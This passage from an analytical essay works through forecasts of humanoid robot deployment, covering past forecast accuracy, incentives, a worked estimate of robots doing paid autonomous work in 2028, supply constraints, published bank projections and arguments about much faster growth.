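Other comparisons found forecasts more accurate. Epoch AI compared a survey's median forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result 72.6%. Only the forecast for the cybersecurity test Cybench was badly off, at 20 points too low. Epoch AI's and Todd's findings can both be right, since Todd's period runs well into 2026. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back after six years at 352 AI scientists'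 predictions for 32 milestones and judged the predictions "just right" overall. By then AI had started to write school essays, but no robot had reached the laundry-folding milestone.

No one appears to have published a similar scoring of robot questions on forecasting platforms. Scoring them would be valuable because the platforms record probabilities and settle each question by rules written in advance. Most of the robot forecasts described here are single numbers or dates, which don't show how sure the forecaster was.

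As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. By that rule, Tesla could take up to three times as long as it promised.

| Tesla's promise | Promised wait | Latest date under the rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million robotaxis by 2020, made in 2019 | At most two years | Start of 2025 | About 30 in Austin in late 2025 |
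| Optimus on sale in 2023, reported in June 2022 | At most 19 months | March 2027 | Tesla now expects the end of 2027 |
| Several thousand robots built, made in January 2025 | 11 months | October 2027 | Probably reached in late 2026 |

The rule works for building the robots but not for making machines that strangers can rely on. The sample is small and comes from one company, and Todd drew the rule from AI software. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that robots will beat expectations because language models did.

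### Incentives and selective memory

The people who know most about a robot often gain from an optimistic forecast. Musk told investors in January 2025 that Optimus would be "overwhelmingly the value of the company", so a nearer date can support Tesla's share price. Ambitious dates may also help a company recruit engineers and hurry its suppliers. Some of Musk's figures are probably goals as much as predictions. Fortune (2026) notes that he has made promises about autonomy for more than a decade and has been far behind schedule.

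Sceptics have interests too. Brooks founded Robust.AI, which sells mobile robots to warehouses and factories, and he has spent decades on approaches that differ from today's learned control. He discloses these interests, and they don't make him wrong, but his views are those of a competitor as well as an expert.

The record is further distorted because people remember overoptimistic forecasts better than those that were correct or too low. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, examined the common argument that today's AI forecasts should be trusted less because people have repeatedly over-hyped AI. The strength of that argument depends on which forecasts people remember. People quote a famous executive's failed promise for years, but they are much less likely to remember Waymo's correct promise to open in two cities. When a research firm's forecast proves too low,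 the firm usually replaces it with a new edition. Electrek's list of five failed predictions by Musk is accurate, but it doesn't show how often he is right because it includes only failures.

A fairer method is to choose the source first, such as every Tesla earnings call since 2021, and then write down each dated claim before looking up what happened. Recording new claims as people make them works even better. For example, in October 2026 Musk promised that within a month or two there would be a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. The deadline for that claim is around 21 December.

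## Building a forecast of robot deployment

Forecasters can avoid some of the mistakes in earlier predictions by first writing the question, then finding comparable products, projecting shipments, checking supply and demand, and turning the result into a range of probabilities. The example throughout this section is the number of humanoids doing paid work without teleoperation at the end of 2028.

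### Writing a question with a clear answer

Words such as "deployed" can be interpreted in different ways. Goldman Sachs' *South Korea's Growing Role in Humanoid Robot Development* (2026) estimates that 10,000 to 15,000 humanoids were already deployed in China in 2025. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* reports that more than 20,000 were built worldwide that year, but that only about 10% of them, or roughly 2,000, were in real-world applications. Both figures may be right, because Goldman Sachs' estimate probably includes robots in laboratories and on stages.

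"Mass production" is no clearer. Someone answering *Will Tesla mass produce humanoid robots* (2024), a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, needs to know whether 1,000 robots would be enough. The prediction-market question *Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2029?* is much more exact. It requires each robot to stand 1.25 to 3 metres tall, weigh 25 to 500 kilograms, run for an hour without external power, and lift a 5-kilogram box and walk ten metres with it. But the walking test excludes wheeled robots, which some factories prefer, so the example here uses a different rule.

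| Part of the question | Rule for the example |
|---|---|
| Which robots | Two arms with hands or grippers, on legs or wheels, at least 1.25 metres tall |
| What work | Handling, sorting, assembling or cleaning things for a user other than the maker, who pays for it |
| How autonomous | Nobody steers the robot for more than 5% of its working time |
| Where | Worldwide |
| By when | At least 80 hours of such work in December 2028 |
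| Who judges | Three people named in advance, using evidence published by June 2029; the middle estimate counts |

The second rule leaves out the robots that Tesla and Xiaomi run in their own factories, though a forecaster could reasonably include them. The last rule is there because the judges will have to estimate how many robots work without teleoperation.

### Choosing reference classes

Denain and Rivière estimated how fast production of several kinds of robot grew between 2022 and 2025. The last column converts each doubling time of T months into yearly growth of 2^(12/T) − 1.

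| Product | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 29% |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 22% |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 9% |

If every trend continued, makers would produce about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider that extrapolation very speculative, because humanoid production started from almost nothing and few buyers have wanted humanoids for useful work. They trust the trend for four-legged robots more, because buyers mostly want those for inspection and security.

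A single customer can use many robots once they do a narrow job well. Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots at over 300 sites, according to 龙, in *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*. AllMind's *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* reports that Goldman Sachs expects the number of driverless taxis to grow from about 7,000 in 2025 to 6 million in 2035, or 96% a year. Because this growth is a forecast, it can't serve as a historical precedent for robot deployment.

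Robots that work can still spread slowly. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with METR's Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls writing that Starship's pavement delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company is far bigger, but its robots are not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects a mixture of repairs, reliability, human labour and thin margins.

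For the example, these cases suggest growth in yearly shipments of 30% in the low scenario, about the rate for drones, and 100% in the middle scenario, a little below the rate for four-legged robots. The high scenario uses 200%, somewhat below the rate for humanoids so far.

### Why early sales can't show the final level

Sales of a new product usually grow fast, slow down and then level off. The logistic curve describes this pattern:

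N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here N is yearly shipments, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is when shipments reach half the ceiling. Shipments grow at the proportional rate r × (1 − N/K). When they are at 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 1% below r, and no shipment count is accurate enough to detect that difference.

The algebra gives the same answer. While N is far below K, the formula is very nearly

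N(t) = (K × e^(−r·t₀)) × e^(rt).

The early data can determine r and the first bracket as a whole, but not K and t₀ separately, because a high ceiling reached late produces the same early sales as a lower ceiling reached sooner.

The three curves in the next table all pass through 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and 55,000 in 2026. The 2026 figure is Counterpoint's count for the first nine months plus about 17,000 for the fourth quarter.

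| Ceiling (robots a year) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 55,000 | 158,000 | 317,000 | 480,000 |
| 5 million | 55,000 | 186,000 | 589,000 | 3.1 million |
| 50 million | 55,000 | 189,000 | 643,000 | 6.7 million |

In 2027 the two higher curves differ by less than 2%, far less than the roughly 30% difference between research firms' counts for the first half of 2026. By 2030 one is more than twice as high as the other. Two points can't determine three constants, and even five or six early years of data would mostly improve the estimate of r.

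The ceiling therefore has to come from other evidence, such as the number of jobs robots could do. In its 2025 forecast, Interact Analysis estimated that humanoids could directly replace 27% of the about 15 million full-time manufacturing workers in the United States, or roughly 4 million, according to RoboticsTomorrow. It put the worldwide potential at 25 million robots a year. That ceiling is so high that it puts almost no limit on sales in 2028.

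For the worked example, makers will have shipped about 73,000 humanoids by the end of 2026. Adding two more years gives these totals by the end of 2028:

1. At 30% growth, shipments are 72,000 in 2027 and 93,000 in 2028, for a total of about 240,000.
2. If they double each year, they are 110,000 and 220,000, for a total of about 400,000.
3. If they triple each year, they are 165,000 and 495,000, for a total of about 730,000.

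All three are slower than the two higher curves in the table. Universities and theme parks may not keep buying at their 2026 rate, and factory orders might not make up the difference immediately. 财联社's *摩根士丹利发布最新人形机器人调查* (2026) reports Morgan Stanley's forecast of about 100,000 humanoid robots in 2027, double the bank's figure for 2026.

### Whether makers could build that many

The part most likely to run short is the precision reducer, a main component of many of the actuators that move a robot's joints. It is a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor turn a heavy joint slowly and with force. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and that a fairly simple humanoid needs six, so a year's output is enough for 500,000 robots. They estimate the same limit for a second type, the cycloidal reducer, because the world makes 2 million a year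 and each robot needs four.

The high case requires 495,000 robots in 2028, which would take nearly all of today's reducer output and leave almost none for other machines. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028, which makes the high case possible. But hands with more actuators could use up the extra supply. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, and if other makers copied that, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers.

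The supply of rare-earth magnets, which most compact, powerful motors contain, is also a risk. Maliarenko reports that a Morgan Stanley analyst expects demand for rare-earth metals to rise. Servo motors are not close to running short, since current output could supply about 4.5 million humanoids a year. But Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) notes that nearly every developer needs critical parts from China and other parts of Asia, so a trade dispute could stop a Western manufacturer's production even without a global shortage.

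Factory space is less of a problem. Denain and Rivière estimate from the plans for Agility's Oregon factory that a plant can produce about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year. At that rate, the high case needs about 5.5 million square feet, roughly the size of Tesla's Texas plant. A company with an unlimited budget can build a factory in China in six to nine months, but building one in the West usually takes two years or more. Converting a car plant takes six to ten months. A new Western factory must already be under way to open in time to affect production in 2028.

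### Whether customers would pay

Morgan Stanley's latest survey covered 94 executives in Chinese manufacturing, industry and services. According to 财联社, 64% said they would probably adopt humanoids within three years, up from 62% in 2025. But their expected adoption dates had slipped by about a year on average, and only 18% of potential adopters were satisfied with how today's robots perform, down five percentage points.

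The share of executives who said a humanoid makes economic sense only below 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) also rose, from 53% to 72% in a year. The average humanoid sold for just under $30,000 in early 2026, and that average includes many small, cheaper models. The executives want to recover their money in 26 months on average, so a $30,000 robot would have to save about $1,150 a month after the cost of repairs and human help. The cost-per-task formula can show whether a robot would save that much in a particular job.

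This is a reason to forecast that a fairly small share of robots will be bought for work, but not that total sales will be low, since most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for other purposes.

### Turning four inputs into one range

As in the earlier estimate for the first half of 2026, the number of humanoids doing paid autonomous work is

robots shipped × share still in service × share bought for work × share working without teleoperation.

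The inputs below are assumptions. The shipment totals come from the growth rates above. The middle value for the share still in service, 70%, allows for some robots being broken or in storage in a fleet where more than half are less than a year old. The share bought for work starts from Interact Analysis's 10% for 2025 and Counterpoint's 18% for factories and warehouses in early 2026. Nobody has published a figure for the last input. The two right-hand columns show the result when one input changes and the other three keep their middle values.

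| Input | Low | Middle | High | Result with this input low | Result with this input high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped by the end of 2028 | 240,000 | 400,000 | 730,000 | 25,200 | 76,700 |
| Still in service | 50% | 70% | 90% | 30,000 | 54,000 |
| Bought for work | 10% | 25% | 50% | 16,800 | 84,000 |
| Without teleoperation | 40% | 60% | 90% | 28,000 | 63,000 |
| All four together | 4,800 | 42,000 | 296,000 | – | – |

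The share of robots bought for work affects the forecast most, changing it by a factor of five. Shipments get nearly all the publicity but change it by a factor of three.

The middle result is already fairly optimistic. If 15% of the 73,000 robots shipped by the end of 2026 were bought for work, and the other inputs are at their middle values, about 4,600 would be doing such work now. Reaching 42,000 would take a ninefold increase in two years.

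All four inputs are unlikely to be low together, or high together, so the bottom row is too wide to use as a forecast. Suppose that each input has a 10% chance of falling below its low value and a 10% chance of exceeding its high one. If the inputs are independent and their errors are roughly proportional, the middle result could be wrong in either direction by a factor of

exp(√(h₁² + h₂² + h₃² + h₄²)), where h = ½ × ln(high / low) for each input.

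The four values of h are 0.56, 0.29, 0.80 and 0.41. The factor is therefore 3.0, which gives an 80% range of 14,000 to 126,000 robots. More than half of the uncertainty comes from the share bought for work.

But the inputs are correlated. If robots become much more reliable, factories will buy more of them and need less teleoperation. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of inputs, the factor rises to 5.2 and the 80% range becomes about 8,000 to 220,000. This gives roughly an 87% chance of at least 10,000 robots and a 25% chance of at least 100,000.

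A forecast can give a wide range and still miss the likely outcome. In Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 17 forecasters estimated how many humanoids for household tasks would be sold before 2031. Their median was 4.7 million, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 1.6 to 11.3 million. Goldman Sachs, which is among the more optimistic banks, now expects 890,000 humanoids of all kinds in 2030. Even the lower end of the Metaculus range looks too high unless home robots improve very suddenly.

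### What should change the forecast

Morgan Stanley's November report lists repeat purchases, productive working hours and efficiency compared with people as signs of progress, according to webindia123's *China's humanoid robot investment set to accelerate* (2026). State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* adds intervention rates, maintenance, safety and the cost of fitting a robot into a site. Each observation of these measures should change a particular input to the forecast.

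| Observation by the end of 2027 | Input to change |
|---|---|
| A customer with a year of output data orders several times as many robots | Bought for work, up |
| Factories and warehouses still take less than 20% of shipments | Bought for work, down |
| Customers publish more than 2,000 working hours per robot a year | Still in service, up |
| Makers replace hands or wrists every few months | Still in service, down |
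| A customer publishes an intervention rate that lets one person look after 20 robots | Without teleoperation, up |
| Reducer makers delay new factories | Shipped, down |

Bayes' rule can show how much to change a forecast after a new observation. It multiplies the odds of an outcome by how many times more likely the observation is if the outcome will happen than if it won't. In the example, the chance of at least 100,000 working robots is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose a repeat order for 1,000 robots by mid-2027 is three times as likely if the number of working robots will reach 100,000 as if it won't. Such an order would raise the odds to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance.

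Benchmark scores should change a forecast less. Morgan Stanley points to a newer model that raised the success rate on one robotics benchmark from 19.6% to 41.2%. That is real progress, but a robot that fails more than half its trials is not ready for a factory. Delivery targets are also weak evidence until customers report what the robots do. UBTECH, for example, aims to deliver around 4,000 industrial and commercial humanoids in 2026, plus 1,500 to 2,000 for households.

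### Published projections for 2030 and later

Long-range forecasts are easier to compare after converting them into yearly growth:

growth = (later number / earlier number)^(1/years) − 1.

Berg Insight, a market-research firm, expects 26 million humanoid robots to ship in 2040, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). To reach that number from 50,000 in 2026, shipments would have to grow 520-fold in 14 years, or by an average of about 56% a year (520^(1/14) ≈ 1.56).

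The table applies the same calculation to other forecasts. China Money Network's *Morgan Stanley Raises China Humanoid Robot Shipment Forecast Amid Accelerated Adoption* (2026) gives the Morgan Stanley figures, and 龙 gives the Goldman Sachs figures. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) gives the Interact Analysis figures, and the rest come from Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI part 2*.

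| Forecaster | Year | Humanoids shipped | Market value | Value per robot | Yearly growth from 50,000 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, China only | 2030 | 446,000 | $15 billion | $34,000 | 73% |
| Goldman Sachs | 2030 | 890,000 | – | – | 105% |
| Interact Analysis | 2035 | Over 700,000 | $15 billion | $21,000 | 34% |
| Goldman Sachs | 2035 | 6.5 million | $138 billion | $21,000 | 72% |
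| Bank of America | 2035 | 10 million | – | – | 80% |
| Berg Insight | 2040 | 26 million | $554 billion | $21,000 | 56% |

Interact Analysis and Goldman Sachs differ by a factor of nine on how many robots people will buy in 2035. They differ little on price, since three of the forecasts imply almost the same value per robot.

The 56% annual growth in Berg Insight's forecast is lower than several other rates in the table, but it must continue for the longest period. If shipments grew by 30% a year instead, they would reach only 2 million in 2040. The forecast's starting point is also doubtful, because the firm's announcement gives 16,000 shipments for 2026, while Counterpoint counted more than twice that many in nine months. The stated growth rate of 63.7% fits a start in 2025, so 2026 is probably an error.

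Goldman Sachs has twice made large increases to its forecast for 2035. In February 2024 the bank quadrupled it to 1.4 million robots (Goldman Sachs, 2024), which implies a previous figure of about 350,000. It was apparently still using 1.4 million in June 2026, when it expected Korean companies to have a 30% share of production in 2035, or 412,000 robots. Around the start of September it raised the forecast to 6.5 million. A forecast range for 2035 should be at least as wide as these revisions.

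Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2026 already looks too high. The bank raised it from 51,000 robots to 75,000, but Counterpoint estimates that makers shipped about 38,000 in the first nine months. To meet the forecast, they would need to ship 37,000 in the last quarter, more than twice as many as in the third, unless Goldman Sachs counts a wider range of robots than Counterpoint does.

金融界's *高盛预计具身智能2030至2035年迎大规模商业化拐点，2035年全球出货量近648万台* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects testing in factories and businesses from 2027 to 2029 and a turning point between 2030 and 2035. Its forecast has percentage growth slowing from 86% a year up to 2030 to 49% a year after that, so "turning point" can only mean that the number of robots becomes large.

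Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2050 is of humanoids in use rather than yearly sales. In 2025 the bank expected more than a billion in use and a market of $5 trillion. CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026) gives a newer market value of $7.5 trillion, still for a billion robots. Keeping a billion in service would take 100 million new humanoids a year if each lasts ten years, or about 330 million if each lasts three. The bank's price forecast now looks too high. It expected a humanoid in rich countries to cost about $150,000 in 2028, and today's average is $30,000, although small Chinese models account for much of the difference.

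Bain, a consultancy, gives a range of $38 billion to more than $200 billion for 2035, which spans other people's projections and has no probability attached. The low end matches Goldman Sachs's 2024 forecast, which the bank has since replaced with $138 billion. At $21,000 per robot, Bain's range covers about 1.8 to 9.5 million robots, so Interact Analysis's forecast falls outside it. Quinn's *“Physical AI” Market Tipped to Hit $200Bn by 2035* reports a very similar range from Barclays, $40 billion to $200 billion. The two ranges may draw on the same sources, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

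### The case for much faster growth

All of these projections assume that robots improve gradually. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, considers what would happen if they became able to do many human jobs, and argues that production could reach about a billion a year within five years:

1. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kilograms each, that is 135 billion kilograms of machinery.
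2. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so the same mass would make 1.7 billion robots.
3. If converting the factories wastes half of that capacity, about 840 million are left.

Costs would fall as output grew. Todd assumes a 20% drop for each doubling, as with solar power. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and 0.8¹⁰ is 0.11, so a $100,000 robot would cost about $11,000. Over three years of continuous work, that is around 40 cents an hour before maintenance. But the result depends heavily on the 20% assumption. Todd notes that the drop in other industries ranges from 5% to 40%, which would give a price from $60,000 to $600.

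Car factories can change products quickly. Ford's plant in Louisville switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months, and Tesla is converting its Model S and Model X lines in Fremont to make Optimus. The argument's weakness is that it measures capacity by weight, whereas a humanoid needs many precision reducers. Making 840 million robots with six planetary reducers each would take about 1,700 times today's reducer output. Todd acknowledges that some part could become the bottleneck and that production could take much longer without the car factories. Going from 10,000 robots to a billion takes 17 years at one doubling a year.

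Wartime production is the usual comparison for a sudden jump in demand. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How quickly could robots scale up?* recalls that output of combat aircraft rose about tenfold in one or two years early in the Second World War, and suggests robots could grow similarly. Denain and Rivière found slower rates. The annual growth factor rose from 1.25 to 2.8 for American fighter production and from 2.57 to 4.47 for tank production. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with government money. Going from 50,000 robots to a billion would take a little over four years at tenfold annual growth, but nearly ten years at 2.8 times.

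Denain and Rivière also estimated how far production could grow if demand jumped at the end of 2027. They think makers could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Makers would spend much of 2028 building factories, so even this scenario would hardly change the worked example.

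Robots that build robots could eventually remove the limits on labour. In a simple model, b is the number of years of robot work needed to make one robot, including its parts, and L is how many years a robot lasts. If every robot does this work, the fleet grows at a continuous rate of

1/b − 1/L.

If b is one year and L is three years, the growth rate is 0.67 per year and the fleet doubles about once a year. If robots last only one year, the fleet doesn't grow, because every new robot replaces a broken one.

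Lee's main objection concerns L. He argues that a learning curve can predict manufacturing costs, but nobody can predict when robots will become durable and easy to repair. A robot that goes back to the factory each week with a worn elbow motor isn't worth buying, however cheap it is. He also expects people to remain necessary for the last 1% of many jobs, such as repairs at a remote mine. Even after a fully capable prototype exists, he estimates it would take 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million to a billion robots.

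Cotra thinks that the bigger obstacle is the robots' control software, which could improve quickly, and that makers are already producing the bodies in growing numbers. She estimates a more than 50% chance that, within ten years, AI systems and robots could maintain and expand themselves without any human labour. Lee puts the chance below 10% even within 20 years.
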